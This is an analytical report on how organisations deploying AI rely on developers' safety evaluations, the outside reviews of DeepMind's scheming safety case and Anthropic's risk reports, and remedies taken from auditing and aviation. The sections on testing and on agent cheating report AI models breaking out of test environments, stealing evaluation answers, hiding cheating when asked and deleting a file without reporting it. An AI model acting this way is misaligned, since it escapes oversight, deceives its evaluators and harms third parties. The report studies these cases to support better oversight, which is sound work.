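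The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regulate British financial firms and have asked them more directly about bought-in AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms. Outside suppliers provided a third of these firms' AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The main reason for partial understanding was that suppliers had built the models.

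That survey also included a question on how firms evaluated AI from outside the firm. Some used the same procedure as for any other software, and some had added conditions for AI, but the published results for this question include no percentages.

The regulators repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to firms. The share was about a third in 2024, judging by that year's figures, although the two surveys may not have covered the same firms.

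凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they described their own behaviour. Firms have some reason to exaggerate their care to a regulator, so the true figure could be higher than 81%.

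This does not show that 81% of banks rely on a developer's safety evaluation. Suppliers gave assurances of *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean either safety or security, so an assurance may be only a promise that customers' data is encrypted, which has little to do with how a model behaves. The supplier is also often not the developer. A bank may buy a fraud detector from a software company that built it on another company's model, and the assurance may cover only the software company's part. A firm that relies "mainly" on its supplier may also still do some testing.

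Many of these firms seem to protect themselves by limiting what the AI may do. According to 凤凰网, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. This works like the safety margin in Heinrich and colleagues' simulation, but even if an agent can't trade, an employee may still trade on a wrong figure it provides.

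### Testing whether it works and testing whether it is safe

For a sepsis model, usefulness and safety largely coincide, because a missed case is both a product failure and a danger to the patient. But a general-purpose model can pass a test of usefulness and still be unsafe. A bank, for example, might check that its chatbot answers 95% of customers' questions correctly without ever trying to make it reveal another customer's balance.

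Most of the testing in these surveys concerns usefulness. In the 2024 bank survey, 88% of firms using AI monitored measures such as accuracy, and 72% monitored whether their models were robust and stable. The hospital survey covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after a model was in use. Bias checks test for one kind of harm, but neither survey reports how many deployers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour.

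Ordinary trials are also unlikely to reveal rare harms. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation in a thousand. A deployer that tries 200 typical conversations has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the problem, and more if the problem occurs only when somebody is trying to cause it. Deployers who have tested a model for usefulness may feel that they have checked it, and so rely on the developer for safety without deciding to.

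The hospital figures may also overstate how much deployers test AI systems, because the question about local testing covered only predictive models, which are easier to check. A hospital can compare predicted with actual sepsis, but a discharge summary written by a language model has no single right answer to compare it with. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* that 31.5% of the same hospitals had generative AI in their records system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

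### The question these surveys leave open

Neither the hospital surveys nor the reported results of the bank surveys show how many deployers rely on a developer's safety evaluation, how many have read the system card for a model they use, or how many would have decided differently if the card had been less reassuring. The closest figure is the 81% of British financial firms that rely mainly on suppliers' assurances, though it is unclear what those assurances cover.

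A survey of who tests bought-in AI systems would have to ask about each use separately, because a bank may test its lending model thoroughly and its email assistant not at all. For each use, it would need to establish which model and version the organisation runs, what safety evidence anyone there read before approving it, and who wrote that evidence. It should ask whether the organisation ran any tests designed to find harm, whose data it used, and whether it ran them before or after people began using the system. It should also ask what result would have stopped the project, because an organisation that can't name one has probably left the decision to somebody else.

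Deployers' survey answers would need checking. The underwriters in the ABN AMRO case who signed a policy without reading it would presumably have said in a survey that they had reviewed it. Researchers could ask respondents to name one weakness that the system card reports, or ask a random sample of them for their test records.

If the survey also recorded which document each deployer based its decision on, researchers could calculate how often two randomly chosen deployers rely solely on the same evaluation, as they can for the Bermuda insurers and their catastrophe models. They could not calculate this from a count of organisations that do no testing.

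The sample should include schools, small companies and local councils as well as hospitals and banks. Hospitals and banks have regulators, specialist staff and long experience of checking what they buy, so they probably test more than most deployers.

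## How developers' own safety evaluations have held up when outsiders looked

Relying on a developer's evaluation does little harm if the evaluation is nearly always right and applies to what the deployer is doing. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders examined several safety assessments of large AI models. They seldom showed that a developer's main conclusion was false, but more than once they found that the published evidence was too weak to support it. A deployer who reads only the conclusion can't tell how well the evidence supports it.

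### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation to do so, and reported that Gemini had done poorly on tests of both.

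For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months checking this argument, working from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end, but they otherwise had little contact with the company.

Outside reviewers of a DeepMind safety case had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. It hadn't defined "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included any incident that caused losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. DeepMind had limited the claim to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything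 or had written it purely as research.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. But in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything. (Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.)

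They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Anyone relying on the safety case needs the second claim to be true.

Barrett and colleagues also praised DeepMind for stating its claim clearly, designing thoughtful tests and releasing them for others to use, and being unusually open about some weaknesses in its own argument. The reviewers didn't show that Gemini could scheme. They had set out to find reasons to think the system unsafe, and used a demanding method, Assurance 2.0, that Bloomfield had helped to develop. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field, so other developers' safety cases might well have done no better.

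Their review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card and too late to inform decisions to adopt the model at release.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that each cover several of its models. In February 2026, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had by then done so well on the usual autonomy tests that the results could no longer rule much out, and the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

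METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, judged in its original review that the survey had too few respondents, and answer options that were too coarse, to show much about the overall risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the published evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the newest model's release, including the results of its own tests.

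Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which its safety policy would treat the acceleration as an early warning. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

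In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

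The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given how uncertain these estimates are. METR's best guess for October was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. But a threshold allows only a yes or a no, and the public got a "no" where the private version had a "perhaps". The speed of Anthropic's research matters little to a hospital, but a system card can lose uncertainty in the same way when a developer reports a borderline result as a statement that a model is below some danger level. Deployers who see only that statement can't tell how uncertain the result was.

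METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but few people outside Anthropic can check them, so most readers have to rely on METR's judgment. News reports then simplified those conclusions. METR had estimated how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

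METR has mostly accepted Anthropic's estimates of catastrophic risk while criticising the arguments for them. That is some reason to trust the estimates, but they were fairly easy to get right, because catastrophes are rare and "low" would be correct for most models so far. METR's agreement is little evidence of how well developers estimate the smaller, more frequent harms that most deployers face.

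### When the testing goes wrong

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real.

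Anthropic had trouble settling on an explanation for the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter to Congress in which the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

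A mistake in a test environment can make the results hard to interpret. If a model attacks a system it believes is simulated, the attack may tell testers little about what it would do to one it believes is real, but the same behaviour is much more worrying if the model had good evidence that the system was real. This ambiguity affects every result from that environment, and a deployer reading a table of scores would not know about it.

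In July, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A score based on stolen answers wouldn't measure the skills the evaluation was meant to test, although the break-in also took considerable skill.

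The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, checked five advanced models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A developer therefore has to examine how a model got its score and can't rely on just asking the model.

Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 the filters were off for some 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report during that period. This doesn't mean the filters were off for customers, and an outsider could have tested them thoroughly on the public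 product without discovering the gap. Anthropic found and disclosed the gap itself.

Outside testers make mistakes too. In December 2026 AISI published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, with the twelfth stopped by an infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI disclosed in its blog post on the results that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended.

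The test may therefore have been easier than its design suggests. But an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. If it had the same extra access, the error alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both newer models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is OpenAI's label for the most dangerous level of ability.

### Different models from one developer

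A deployer might respond to all this by finding a careful developer and trusting its evaluations from then on. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, can be used to check how similar one developer's models are. One of its tests gives AI agents ordinary tasks in which they could cheat. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

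The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
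| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The difference in generation could explain much of that gap, but Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated more than twice as often as Neon. A company that was satisfied with Neon and switched to another Google model could get an agent that cheats much more often.

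Knowing only a model's developer still helps a deployer guess how much the model cheats. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each pair from those companies in the table has similar scores. For Google's models, however, the guess could be wrong by a factor of eight.

These rates are averages over the scenarios, so a scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points. Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23. A deployer whose work resembled one of those two would need to know which pattern holds. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes the test harder for others to check. The company sells AI security, so it also gains if companies worry about such differences.

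### What system cards leave out

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA's report points out. These evaluations concentrate on a few severe dangers. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and whether the model could help improve AI itself. It also has a change log, so a deployer who read the card on release day may not have read the current version.

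Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared how 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 later evaluations covered social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time in some areas, including bias. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously. But outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows, for instance, where its training data came from. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulator required them.

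Overall openness seems to have fallen as well. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models after release and the effects of that use. Information about use would be particularly valuable to deployers, who could learn what had gone wrong for others.

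The index measures disclosure, and a developer can be very open about a dangerous model. A long report may also not address the reader's problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages. In its part on misaligned models, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, and devotes most of its discussion of safeguards to internal use. A bank that wanted to learn what might go wrong with a customer service agent would find little in the report written for that purpose.

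Anthropic lists limitations, including that its models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes, and that some forms of bad behaviour may appear only in certain contexts. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which shouldn't count as an independent opinion because AI judges often share one another's errors.

### Why a correct evaluation may not apply

Suppose a developer's evaluation is correct and complete. It still describes one model, in one set-up, handling one mix of requests. If requests of type *i* make up a share wᵢ of the test, and the model fails on a fraction rᵢ of them, its overall failure rate is

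w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A deployer will get the same rate by design only if its own shares and failure rates match the developer's.

Suppose 99% of the questions in the developer's test are general and 1% are about drug doses. The model fails on 0.1% of the general questions and 10% of the dose questions, so the developer correctly reports a failure rate of about 0.2%. A pharmacy then uses the model, unchanged, for a customer chatbot, and 40% of its customers ask about doses. The chatbot's failure rate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 4%, which is 20 times the published figure.

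Deployers usually change something. The pharmacy might start with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any customer's message. It finds the chatbot evasive, so it adds an instruction to answer directly and not refer people elsewhere. The model may have been safe on difficult dose questions because it told people to ask a pharmacist. If so, the new instruction removes that protection, and the failure rate on those questions rises above 10%.

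The pharmacy then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on old conversations between customers and staff. This changes the model's internal parameters, so it can affect every failure rate, including those on subjects that never came up in the conversations. Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, though less than training on harmful data did (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may keep their refusals better. But the developer measured its published refusal rate before the pharmacy trained the model.

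Next the pharmacy connects the chatbot to its ordering system. Even if the model makes no more mistakes than before, each one can do more damage, because a wrong dose that a customer might have questioned on the screen can now become a wrong delivery. The chatbot can also fail in new ways that the developer's test didn't cover, such as following instructions hidden in a supplier's message.

The developer releases a new version, and the pharmacy's software switches to it. The new version may be better on average but worse on dose questions. The pharmacy wrote its prompt to correct the old version's tendencies, so the prompt may overcorrect the new one. The pharmacy can no longer be sure that its earlier trials or the old system card apply.

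Developers sometimes extend an evaluation to models they haven't tested. Barrett and colleagues describe an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. DeepMind set its alert thresholds so that if a model stayed below one, the company could assume that models built before the next regular round of tests would not reach the corresponding danger level either. That assumption is reasonable if progress is slow and steady. The reviewers objected that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities in question, such as a model's understanding of its situation, because they make the model more useful. A report's cutoff date can also leave gaps. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to 15 July, before Opus 5 was released.

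The changes can also interact. Neumann and Singh compare an AI system to a blended soup, in which one can't always pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. They list several ways components can alter what a model does, some of which look harmless. For example, an app that shows only the first two sentences of each reply could cut off the warning that made a reply safe. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often such interactions cause harm. Agents make the problem harder because they may choose their tools as they go, so there may be no fixed system to test.

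Some findings hold up under these changes better than others. If a developer shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, a new system prompt won't remove that ability, though filters and restrictions may stop people from using it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a finding of this kind. AISI turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and cautioned that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards operate. A finding that a model *can't* do something is less likely to hold, because better tools or further training might give it the ability. Deployers should therefore be more careful about applying reassuring results to their own systems than alarming ones.

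### Who gets to look

Outsiders have published only a few reviews of developers' safety assessments. Barrett and colleagues named METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, which began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as the closest work to their own. Anthropic's known errors partly reflect how much it has let others see. A developer that publishes no detailed argument and invites no reviewers will have fewer known errors, whatever the quality of its work.

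Outside reviewers have had widely varying access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of the report and other material. For the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the report itself. In the study of research speed, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff for eleven weeks, but it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

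Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Still, a veto right makes published reviews less informative. If four reviews in ten were harsh and developers blocked half of the harsh ones, readers would see two harsh reviews out of eight and would underestimate how common the problem was. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review, but readers might not find out if it had.

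Someone other than the developer's management could choose the reviewers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August report.

These selection effects probably work in opposite directions. Developers that open themselves to review may be more careful than the rest, which would make the published record too favourable to the industry. Reviewers who look for faults, as Barrett and colleagues did, may make the industry look worse than it is. There are also too few cases to estimate a failure rate. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk in all three of its reviews of the February and August reports. But even if developers reached the wrong conclusion 63% of the time, three conclusions picked at random would all be right about 5%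 of the time, and these three weren't a random sample, since they came from one developer and had one reviewer.

Testers such as Gray Swan can avoid some of this selection by choosing for themselves which released models to test. But they see only what a customer sees, and they usually start testing a model when deployers start using it.

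## Arrangements that keep more than one judgement in play

Deployers can become less dependent on a developer's evaluation by giving whoever does the evaluation a stronger reason to get it right, or by adding a second evaluation by someone likely to make different mistakes. Most arrangements do one of these much better than the other.

### Making the assessor share the loss

A lead underwriter pays part of any claim on a risk it has misjudged, while a developer whose evaluation was wrong may lose only some sales. The developer could narrow this gap by contract, for example with a warranty to pay part of a deployer's losses if the model fails in a way that the system card ruled out. A law could also make the developer liable to the people harmed.

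Suppose another round of tests would cost a developer £1 million and prevent £10 million of expected losses among its customers. If the developer bears none of those losses, it gains only reputation from running the tests, but if it bears more than 10% of them, it saves money.

The best evidence that such a stake matters comes from bank loans, where lead banks kept a larger share when the borrower was harder for other lenders to assess. But this shows only that lenders value the lead bank's stake, not how much more carefully an AI developer with a similar stake would test.

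A warranty can also show deployers, before anything goes wrong, where a developer trusts its own evaluation. For example, a developer might agree to pay a hospital for failures in drafting letters but refuse to cover medical advice.

The developer would add the warranty's expected payouts to its price. The warranty should cover only part of each loss, because a deployer that expects full compensation has less reason to be careful. The developer and deployer would argue about what caused a loss, especially if the deployer had changed the system prompt or fine-tuned the model. The developer might also insure its share, as underwriters in the London spiral did, and so lose the incentive the warranty was meant to create.

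A warranty can't fully cover a loss larger than the developer can pay. For the largest disasters, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests several remedies, including a mutual insurer for developers of the most advanced models. The members of a mutual pay one another's claims, so each developer would have a reason to examine its rivals' models, and few others are as well qualified to do it. These examinations would add a second judgement, which a warranty doesn't. However, the members might use similar tests, and each might judge the others leniently in the hope of the same treatment.

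### Choosing the auditor by lot

A developer can hire an outside evaluator, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same incentive. From 1996, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to send the regulator a yearly audit, with readings from three visits in different seasons. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

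Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the readings.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For each of the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

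In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups. The table gives approximate figures calculated from the study's estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to repeat checks |
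|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Plants with an auditor chosen by lot | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors had falsely passed about 29% of the readings. The new system cut this by about four fifths.

The readings for soot and dust suggest that auditors had been making up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. At plants that chose their own auditor, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. The new system reduced the cheating but didn't end it, since auditors still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

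Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants randomly assigned to them than at their other plants, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The more accurate audits probably changed behaviour at the dirtiest plants because the regulator was likely to act on the results. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power.

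Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, though, because every auditor in the new system got the bonus scheme at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked the readings.

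The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of about $7,300, and warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. Two years may also be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors.

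AI developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay evaluators it chose by lot. An evaluator could then report bad results without worrying about losing its next contract. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests.

Two differences would make this harder than in Gujarat. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but very few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. If there were only three, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Also, everyone in Gujarat agreed on what to measure. Repeating a developer's tests would expose invented or careless results, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were the right ones. Epic's accuracy figure for its sepsis model might have passed such a check, because the problem was how Epic had defined sepsis.

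Choosing the report's author by lot makes the report more honest, but every deployer would still depend just as much on a single report for each model.

### A second authority that looks for itself

In aviation, several authorities have long approved the same aircraft. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the review, and the others approve the aircraft after a lighter one. In March 2017, both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor failed.

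According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately pointed out to the European agency that MCAS was new or critical. Its staff had concentrated on the features they were told were new, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers.

The FAA hadn't properly assessed MCAS either. After the crashes, it asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review its work. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), describes how the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, some of whom were reportedly under undue pressure. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without updating all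 the certification documents. The draft pilot manual had described MCAS but the final version didn't, so the FAA staff who assessed training needs weren't fully aware of it.

The European regulator had therefore relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so the aircraft's two approvals rested on little more than one judgement about MCAS.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued emergency instructions for pilots on 7 November, and EASA endorsed and published them the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

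China grounded the aircraft the next day, EASA the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March. Fortune (2019) reported that Britain and Australia had broken with a convention of accepting the FAA's view, and that each new grounding helped to legitimise China's. Some regulators may have been copying one another again, this time by being cautious. Copying a grounding is easier to defend, because a mistaken grounding costs money but can be reversed.

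On 1 April, EASA told the FAA that there would be "no delegation" in approving the 737 Max's return, according to the BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety*. About 20 EASA experts then worked on the aircraft for about 20 months (EASA, 2020). If they worked on nothing else, they spent about 400 person-months on it, a hundred times the effort behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

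EASA's reviewers looked well beyond MCAS, and found that damage to one bundle of wires could also move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch. Boeing had assumed pilots would notice certain autopilot faults within half a second. EASA thought the evidence for this was too weak, so it assumed a full second and set a more cautious minimum height for using the autopilot. Boeing also hadn't done suitable tests of how a sensor failure would affect a type of high-precision flying, so EASA ran its own in a simulator. The results didn't fully meet its regulatory objective, and it banned the aircraft from such operations. In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents.

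EASA cleared the modified aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Although both authorities cleared it, EASA's own work had led to extra restrictions and to changes in how Boeing assesses safety.

EASA still wasn't fully independent. Its director, Patrick Ky, said that it had done its own tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us", according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). But EASA acknowledges in a footnote to its report that it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because it needed Boeing's simulator and the pandemic had limited its access.

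For AI, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could do this, or a health regulator could assess a model on behalf of every hospital in the country. Either would need enough staff, access to the model before release, and the power to stop deployers from using it, as EASA had for aircraft. The second authority should also choose some of its tests without the developer's guidance, because reading the system card first and testing what it highlights would repeat EASA's mistake of 2017.

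Keeping such an authority independent may be harder than setting it up. Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had become less and less involved in American projects under an agreement in force since 2011. Each year without an accident makes the second check look more like wasted effort. AIN (2019) reported that after the crashes, he thought other authorities would probably want a second opinion on the FAA's decisions.

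### Writing down a judgement first

A much cheaper option, which deployers can carry out on their own, is to have each person reviewing the model write down, before anyone opens the system card, what could go wrong and how likely it is. The reviewers then read the card and write down a second estimate.

Suppose five people at a hospital put the chance of a serious problem at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%. After reading a reassuring card, all five say 5%. If the hospital has recorded their first estimates, it can see that they disagreed before reading the card, and someone can ask the person who said 40% what worried her. She may know that her ward uses an abbreviation that has a different meaning everywhere else. If the card doesn't deal with that, her first estimate was probably better than her second.

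This takes perhaps an hour of each person's time. After a few dozen decisions, the hospital could compare both sets of estimates with what happened and see whether reading cards makes its staff more accurate. The method works less well if the reviewers already know that every other hospital uses the model. Its value to real deployers is uncertain, because most of the support for it comes from theory and laboratory games, such as those in which people gave in to a majority despite having good evidence of their own.

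A group of deployers could go further and choose some members to test without deferring to anyone. In the example based on Sgroi's work, nine of fifty deployers decided alone, and the other 41 did much better as a result. An association of fifty hospitals could draw nine by lot each year, so each would test every five or six years on average. The nine could run the model on their own patients' records without showing staff the output, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis model, so no patient would depend on an untested system. Each hospital would report its verdict before hearing the others'.

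The testers would still need some facts from the developer, such as what data the model was trained on. The association could pass these on but withhold the developer's conclusion that the model is safe. It would have to pay the nine for their work, because otherwise a hospital drawn in the lottery would be tempted to do a quick test and report no problems.

### Sharing tests and bad results

In the earlier example of fifty deployers, a £20,000 test was worth £4,000 to each, so none would buy it alone. If they split the cost, each pays £400. A second independent test, worth £800 to each, is also worth buying at that price. A third would be worth only £160 to each, so they should stop at two.

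They could spend the money on one thorough test or on many quick ones. Suppose ten deployers each run a quick test that has a 20% chance of catching a particular flaw. If they keep the results to themselves, each has a 20% chance of finding out about it. If they share what they find and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

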